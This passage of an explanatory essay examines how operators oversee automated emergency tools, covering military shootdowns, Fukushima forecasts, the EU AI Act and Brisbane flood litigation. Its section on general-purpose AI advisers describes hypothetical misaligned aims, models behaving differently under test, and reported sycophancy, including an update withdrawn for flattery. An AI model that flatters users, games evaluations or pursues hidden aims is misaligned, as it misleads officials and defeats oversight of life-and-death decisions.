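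Both can be right, because they concern different decisions. The concentration at any place is the amount released multiplied by a dilution factor that depends on the weather. If the map gives Tsushima a value of 20 and a town to the south-west a value of 1, Tsushima gets 20 times as much as the town, whether the release is large or small. That ratio is enough for someone choosing between the two places, but someone deciding whether to leave home at all needs to know the amount released, since 20 times a trivial dose may still be trivial.

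Even the ratio is valid only for a release at a particular hour. The wind was carrying material south early on 15 March and north-west by the afternoon. A family that relied on the morning's map and drove north could have entered the plume that afternoon. Needless evacuation was dangerous too. The parliamentary commission found that at least 60 patients from nearby hospitals and care homes had died by the end of March in connection with the evacuation.

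In October 2014 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after the Fukushima accident, decided not to use SPEEDI's predictions for evacuations. It argued that nobody can forecast when a damaged reactor will release material, and that a wrong prediction could send people into the plume. People within about 5 km now leave when the plant's condition crosses a fixed threshold, before any release. Those between 5 and 30 km stay indoors and leave if measured radiation passes a set level.

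Measurements are more reliable than predictions, but they come only after the material has arrived. Several prefectures objected to losing the forecast maps, and in 2016 the national government let them use dispersion forecasts on their own responsibility. A compromise would have been to use the maps to choose evacuation routes but never to trigger an evacuation.

### Four different failures

| | Was the output right? | What was missing | Who had to act on it |
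|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | No | A view of the wider airspace | The battery's crew |
| *Vincennes* | Yes, on height and position | Height on the captain's screens | The captain |
| Tsunami warning | Right category, heights far too low | A quick measure that works above magnitude 8 | The agency, then mayors and residents |
| SPEEDI | Direction only, and only for a given hour | Data on the release | Nobody clearly |

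More time would have helped the Patriot crew, but it might have done little for the *Vincennes*, whose adviser had the correct altitude on his console throughout and didn't look at it. The meteorological agency could have made a better estimate by waiting, but people needed those minutes to flee. Officials had days to question SPEEDI's maps, yet nobody had the job of deciding what the maps could be used for. In Altadena too, most of the delay came before anyone used the alert software.

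Advice to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crew if it had come with another source of information. It would have been bad advice on the *Vincennes*, and also at Überlingen, where the crew that disregarded the machine went the wrong way.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody records

Investigators know the outcome when they judge a decision, and their verdicts depend on how far they allow for that. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time" and found that he had no other prudent course. Navy investigators judged the decision of the *Gettysburg*'s captain against the "totality of information available" to him. They called it neither responsible nor prudent, and the Navy relieved him. The two cases differed in the standard applied as well as in their facts. By the second standard, the correct height on his adviser's console would have counted against Rogers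 too. Hawley describes the Patriot shootings as almost inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with one error in 20,000 flights.

Critics of the decision to withhold SPEEDI's maps can pick out the ones that pointed north-west because they know where the contamination fell. Officials had a new map every hour, its direction set by the forecast wind, and did not know which map would matter.

The response to one disaster can also contribute to the next. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark*, which had not fired at it, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing, and Rogers was working under those revised rules on the *Vincennes*. An inquiry has to look at both ships to see both the danger of firing too late and the danger of firing too soon.

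Choosing cases because they ended badly also leaves out the times when the same habits worked. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through one Gulf control centre in one week of July 1988. The day before Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down, another American ship, USS *Halsey*, warned off an Iranian F-14 without firing, which the investigation records only because of the shootdown. Public accounts of the Iraq war list Patriot's 11 engagements, but they don't count how often a crew doubted a symbol on the screen, waited a few seconds and saw it reclassified as an aircraft. Without that number, nobody can say how often Patriot crews trusted the software too much.

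## Keeping the power to refuse, change and stop

Patriot crews in 2003 had the authority to hold their fire, but their training had given them little practice in questioning the software. Command can weaken in the same way in a flood control room or a dispatch centre, even if the rules don't change. An officer may still sign every order but no longer have enough practice in questioning the software to refuse one.

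### How command drains away

#### Two hundred recommendations an hour

Suppose the flood-room software now covers the whole county and produces 200 recommendations an hour. If the officer never pauses, she has 18 seconds for each. A proper check takes three minutes, so she can do 20 an hour. The county would need ten officers to check everything.

If she checked every recommendation in order, those arriving two minutes into her shift would wait more than 15 minutes, which was all the time she had to decide about the levee. She could instead sign everything and check a random 20 each hour. At the 5 per cent error rate used earlier, the software makes ten mistakes an hour, and about one would be in her sample. At the 40 per cent catch rate, she would catch 0.4 on average. If she checked the 20 recommendations that the software marked as least certain, and 32 per cent of those were wrong, she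 would catch about 2.6 mistakes an hour, and more than seven would still go out with her signature.

Giving her fewer decisions might fix this, but telling her to be more careful won't. If 150 of the 200 recommendations follow from one rule, such as closing an underpass when the gauge beside it reaches a set level, she can spend her three minutes on that rule. Three officers could then check the other 50 one by one.

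#### Fading skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. If the computer decides faster than the operator can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest and the operator is most out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

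Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that using AI can weaken doctors' own skills at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using it to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when no software was prompting them.

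Some skills last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but many struggled to track the aircraft's position without a map display or to recognise a failed instrument. A flood officer who doubts a forecast needs skills of this second kind. A drill that tests only whether she can sound the sirens would not show if she had lost them.

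#### Evidence, suppliers and blame

The officer needs information from outside the software to refuse its advice sensibly, but that information looks like a waste of money when the model is good. If the model is right 19 times in 20, a levee patrol will usually confirm what it predicted. A county that cuts the patrol to save money loses the evidence that could justify a refusal when the model is wrong.

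Authorities can also become unable to do without a supplier. In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, an alert system used by many American towns and counties. They still had the legal power to warn residents but temporarily lost their usual way of doing it. CodeRED's owner, Crisis24, abandoned the old platform and rebuilt the service from a March 2025 backup, which lacked anyone who had signed up since then.

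An officer may have the time, skill and evidence to refuse a recommendation and still be afraid to do so. If a wrong refusal and a wrong acceptance would harm residents equally, she should refuse any recommendation that is more likely to be wrong than right. But if a wrong refusal would also damage her career five times as much as a wrong acceptance, it is in her own interest to refuse only when the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than five in six (about 83 per cent).

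Temporary permissions can also become permanent. During a severe flood, a county might let the software send orders unless the officer vetoes them within five minutes, because nobody has time to approve each one. If the arrangement works and nobody is responsible for ending it, it may still be running on quiet nights, when the officer has time to approve each order herself.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

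The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to protect the power to refuse. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

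*How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the high-risk list's entry on emergency work, which includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets priorities among them. Examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerts the call-taker, much as Corti's did in Copenhagen, and a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews.

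The list of high-risk uses does not include general forecasting of floods, fires and earthquakes, or transcribing calls. The high-risk duties might therefore not apply to a river forecast, even if an officer evacuated 900 homes because of it, but they would apply to software that helps sort individual calls.

None of these duties applies to emergency dispatch yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

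| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Emergency-call or dispatch tool first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Earlier dispatch tool intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Earlier dispatch tool for private operators only | Only if its design changes significantly |

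The exemption for earlier tools applies to a model as a whole, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before December 2027 can go on selling identical ones under the old rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but an unchanged tool in a public dispatch centre has two more years. A significant redesign ends the exemption, which gives suppliers some reason to put off major improvements.

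A weaker duty already requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but under the amended Act they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. The experiments described earlier partly support this, since students who saw the word "Verify" on every instruction made as many errors as those who didn't. A stop button also doesn't help an officer who has 18 seconds per recommendation decide when to press it. The rule requiring competent and authorised overseers could help more if regulators interpret it as also requiring enough time and staff.

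### Can oversight rules legitimise a flawed tool?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They fail to spot bad advice and often override good advice. He also argued that the policies give flawed tools unearned legitimacy, because an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person with the final say. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea".

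One of the Commission's examples, which closely fits Green's argument, is software that interprets flood or wildfire data to help decide where to station crews in advance. Such a tool is on the high-risk list in principle, but it is exempt from the duties because analysts and "the competent commander" will evaluate and confirm its output. The Commission treats the commander's check as a safeguard without considering whether she has the time or information to make one. If she confirms everything, the tool is deciding where the crews go while remaining exempt from the high-risk duties.

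The European Commission doesn't always reason this way. It classifies software that alerts call-takers as high-risk, even though a person makes the decision. Its examples are also open to challenge. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

One reply to Green is that a human check can be worth having even if it is unreliable, as long as nobody treats it as the only protection. Kahn and colleagues accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they think the best hope is to adjust technical and human fail-safes to each other. The AI Act likewise sets requirements for accuracy, data and risk management alongside oversight. Another reply is that better design can improve oversight, as it did for the pilots who could see how confident their icing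 aid was.

Green proposes that before using a tool, an agency should show why it needs the tool, produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned, and get public approval. Much of his evidence comes from courts and welfare offices, where an agency that rejects a tool can keep deciding cases as before. In emergencies, people can also die if an agency keeps an old method that misses cardiac arrests or underestimates tsunamis. His proposal still applies, because evidence that a tool saves lives would show why the agency needs it, and the agency can meet all three requirements before the flood season. Seattle had years to do so before it began using its prompts on emergency calls.

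### The Brisbane flood litigation

The courts that heard the claims over the Brisbane floods of January 2011 are among the few to have examined in detail how officials used forecasts during an emergency, and they reached opposite results. The software was a conventional flood model, but the legal questions would be much the same for AI.

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores the region's drinking water and holds back floods. Four engineers decided how much water to release, guided by a flood manual, the model and official rainfall forecasts. After extreme rain from 9 to 11 January, they had to release very large amounts of water to keep the dam from failing, while rivers downstream were also high. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) puts the dam's share at 39 to 51 per cent of the peak flow at one gauge above the city. A sports shop, Rodriguez & Sons, sued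 on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses, arguing that the engineers should have released more water earlier.

The manual's priorities depended largely on the predicted water level in the dam. Below 68.5 metres, the engineers were mainly to keep rural bridges open. Above that, the priority moved towards protecting the city, and above 74 metres it became saving the dam. Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, report that on 6 January an engineer's simulation gave a peak of 68.51 metres if he released no water. That was one centimetre over the threshold, so the strategy could depend on whether a prediction should include planned releases, and the two courts read the manual differently.

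| | Trial judge, 2019 | Court of Appeal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Would a reasonably competent engineer have acted differently? | Was the conduct so unreasonable that no public authority could properly think it reasonable? |
| The manual | Requirements that the engineers had drafted and then failed to apply | "a practical document addressed to engineers, not lawyers" |
| Predicted water level | Assumes no releases | Takes releases into account |
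| Forecasts on 7 January | Required a move to protecting the city | Supported such a move but did not compel it |
| Pausing the gates for five hours at the city council's request | Unreasonable | Not unreasonable enough for liability |

The trial judge found the engineers negligent and divided liability among their employers: 50 per cent to Seqwater, which owned and ran the dam, 30 per cent to another water company, SunWater, and 20 per cent to the State of Queensland. Seqwater won its appeal, but the other two had already settled, so the claimants recovered only half of their damages, according to the legal journal Hearsay. Australia's High Court declined to hear the case in April 2022.

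The reversal did not establish that the engineers had taken reasonable care. Under a Queensland statute, a public authority can do something a reasonable person would not have done and still escape liability, unless no public authority could defend that conduct. *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the state government's lawyers at Crown Law, says the ruling gives public authorities more scope to defend negligence claims. A private company that sold the flood model could not rely on the statute.

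The appeal also did not give officials permission to ignore forecasts. Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' solicitors, note that Seqwater lost its ground of appeal about weather forecasts. But the court allowed for uncertainty in forecasts. On the morning of 9 January, the forecast for the next 24 hours was 40 to 60 mm of rain, but more than 140 mm fell. That afternoon, the engineers expected the dam to stay below 72.5 metres. Six hours later, a model run with the newest rainfall forecast gave 75.11 metres.

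The 2019 judgment implies that an agency should be careful about what it writes down, because if its manual tells staff to use a forecast, a court may treat that as the standard of care. "Heat of the moment" will not excuse a failure that lasted for days. An officer who departs from the forecast should therefore record why. The 2021 judgment allows more discretion. An officer in a Queensland public authority can follow or refuse a model's advice without making her employer liable, as long as her choice falls within a fairly wide range.

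Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021) reports that the appeal court counted the agreement among four experienced engineers in Seqwater's favour. That reasoning would be risky as a guide to safety. The agreement is fair evidence of what competent people considered reasonable, but weaker evidence that the engineers were right, because they shared a manual, a model and a strategy set by the senior engineer.

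Brisbane would have flooded even with better decisions. The best sequence of releases that the claimants' expert proposed would have cut the peak flow from 10,700 cubic metres a second to about 8,300, and under the manual, any flow over 4,000 counted as damaging to the city.

### Operators who take the blame

In Brisbane, the claimants sued the engineers' employers, not the engineers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has studied cases in which the operator took most of the blame. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such an operator to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over what the technology did.

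One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before the collision but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

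The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people cannot do this kind of task well for long. Elish argues that investigators who stop at the operator's mistake leave the same design in place for the next operator. That argument applies even when the operator is partly at fault.

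Sometimes the person blamed has done nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers believed the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. A flood officer who knew about the case would expect little support if she contradicted a system her employer trusted.

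An officer who signs 200 orders an hour could become a moral crumple zone too, taking the blame for mistakes caused by a workload that her manager chose.

### General-purpose AI as a crisis adviser

Most of the tools described so far do one job, but a general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model, can summarise the forecasts, draft an evacuation plan and recommend flooding the farmland instead of the housing estate. This breadth is most useful in emergencies that nobody planned for, when no specialised tool exists. But TCAS and the Maeslant barrier were suitable for automation because each had a narrow task and a fixed aim. Crisis advice has neither, so nobody can calculate an error rate for it as they can for water-level forecasts. A single fluent paragraph of advice may also combine a fact, a recommended action and a judgement about whose losses matter most.

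A model's good record on facts doesn't show that its aims are sound. Suppose two systems predict river levels equally well, but one ranks its recommendations by how many people they protect and the other by how little criticism the county will receive. On most nights the two rankings agree, because flooding a housing estate would both endanger people and draw criticism. If they differ on one night in 100, there is a 61 per cent chance that they will agree throughout 50 nights of use. When they do differ, river gauge readings can't show which one served the county's aims. Testing the systems on invented dilemmas would reveal more, but a model that can tell a test from a real flood might behave differently in each.

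Developers can't yet settle the question. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims other than the intended ones) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their training or the safeguards around them. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

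METR was assessing catastrophic risks, not flood advice. Still, if a leading developer can't confidently rule out serious misalignment, a county can't assume that someone has ruled out a slight bias in how a model weighs farmland against housing. And as models become more capable, it will be less safe to rely on their being unable to do great harm.

An AI adviser can also fail more simply, by agreeing with whoever is asking. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tailor their answers to users' stated views and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Newer models may be better, but the episode shows that a supplier can change how an adviser behaves between one shift and the next. If an officer who prefers to wait asks whether waiting is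 reasonable, the AI may give her a persuasive case for waiting. She would learn more by describing the situation without giving her own view and asking for the strongest objections to each option.

On this evidence, a commander can reasonably use a general-purpose model to list options, look for gaps in a plan and draft messages. She should write down her priorities before she consults it, so that she can see when a recommendation rests on different priorities. The model should not have the passwords for sending alerts or opening gates, so that bad advice can do harm only if a person acts on it.

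### Safeguards and the evidence for them

#### Expiry dates

Every permission for software to act should specify the action, the conditions, the person who granted it and the date it ends. After that date, the software again needs approval before it acts. The county should choose an end date outside the flood season so that the permission doesn't lapse during an emergency.

Experience with emergency powers suggests that an expiry date alone is not enough to limit an AI tool's authority. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Renewal therefore has to depend on results that could prevent it, such as the tool's error rate over the past season and a fresh test of the people who review it. Someone who doesn't benefit from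 the tool should make the decision. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from politics, not control rooms.

#### A second source and a reversible first step

A second source of advice protects the officer only if it makes different mistakes. If two sources are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second source is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases, ten times as often.

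A second language model is a poor independent check on the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In a flood, a person with a torch on the levee is a better second source than another model using the same gauges, even if the person is less accurate on average.

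When the sources disagree, the officer can start with a step that she can undo. Suppose she sends buses to the estate before deciding whether to evacuate it, which cuts the evacuation time from 35 minutes to 20. With 50 minutes' lead time, she now has 30 minutes to decide instead of 15, enough for a patrol to report back. If the patrol finds low water, she can send the buses back. North American grid operators and the relief agencies on the Jamuna did the same when they took their cheapest steps on the weakest evidence. This approach fails when the first step can't be undone, as with releasing drinking water from a dam.

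#### Drills without the tool

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of how skills decline when people stop using them. People lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and they lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which matches what Casner found in airline pilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A flood agency can give its officers similar practice by replaying an old flood with the model switched off and asking them to predict the next three hours from gauges and radar. The exercise doesn't put the public at risk, and the agency can score the predictions.

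Agencies should also run drills in which the tool gives wrong recommendations, because in a real emergency it may fail without shutting down. New Zealand's grid staff had practised their switching steps before the 2024 solar storm, but carrying out a plan is a different skill from refusing one.

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards and review their policies as the technology changes. They cite Tesla, whose drivers could receive new automated features in a software update that came with written notes but no test. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part. A dispatch centre could treat a major update as a new tool and let staff use it on live calls only after they have practised with it.

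#### Protection for refusing in good faith

An agency can promise not to punish an officer who refuses advice for a reason she honestly held and wrote down, even if she turns out to be wrong. The best evidence for such a promise comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report their mistakes and largely shielded those who did from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to nearly 1,000. The increase shows how strongly fear of punishment can discourage people from speaking up, though reporting a mistake afterwards is easier than rejecting an AI's advice during a flood.

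The promise should also cover officers who accept advice in good faith. If it protects only refusals, an anxious officer will refuse too often, and relying too little on the AI also leads to deaths. Whether she accepted or refused the advice, the promise should not protect an officer who ignored plain evidence, such as a patrol's report on her desk.

#### Records of advice followed and refused

As suggested earlier for hurricane forecasters, the county should record what the officer saw, which version of the software produced the recommendation, what she did and why, and what the river did next. If it records only her refusals, it will learn about her mistaken overrides but not about the bad recommendations she accepted.

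Supervisors can also use the records to tell whether anyone is still checking. If 5 per cent of 200 recommendations are wrong, an officer who catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the good advice should refuse about ten. The chance of her refusing none is about one in 50,000. If the log for a busy night shows 200 approvals and no refusals, either the software was unusually good or the officer had stopped reading the recommendations, and a supervisor can find out which by checking a sample the next morning.

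The AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That may be long enough for a dispatch centre with thousands of calls, but a county that floods every five years could delete one flood's records long before the next.
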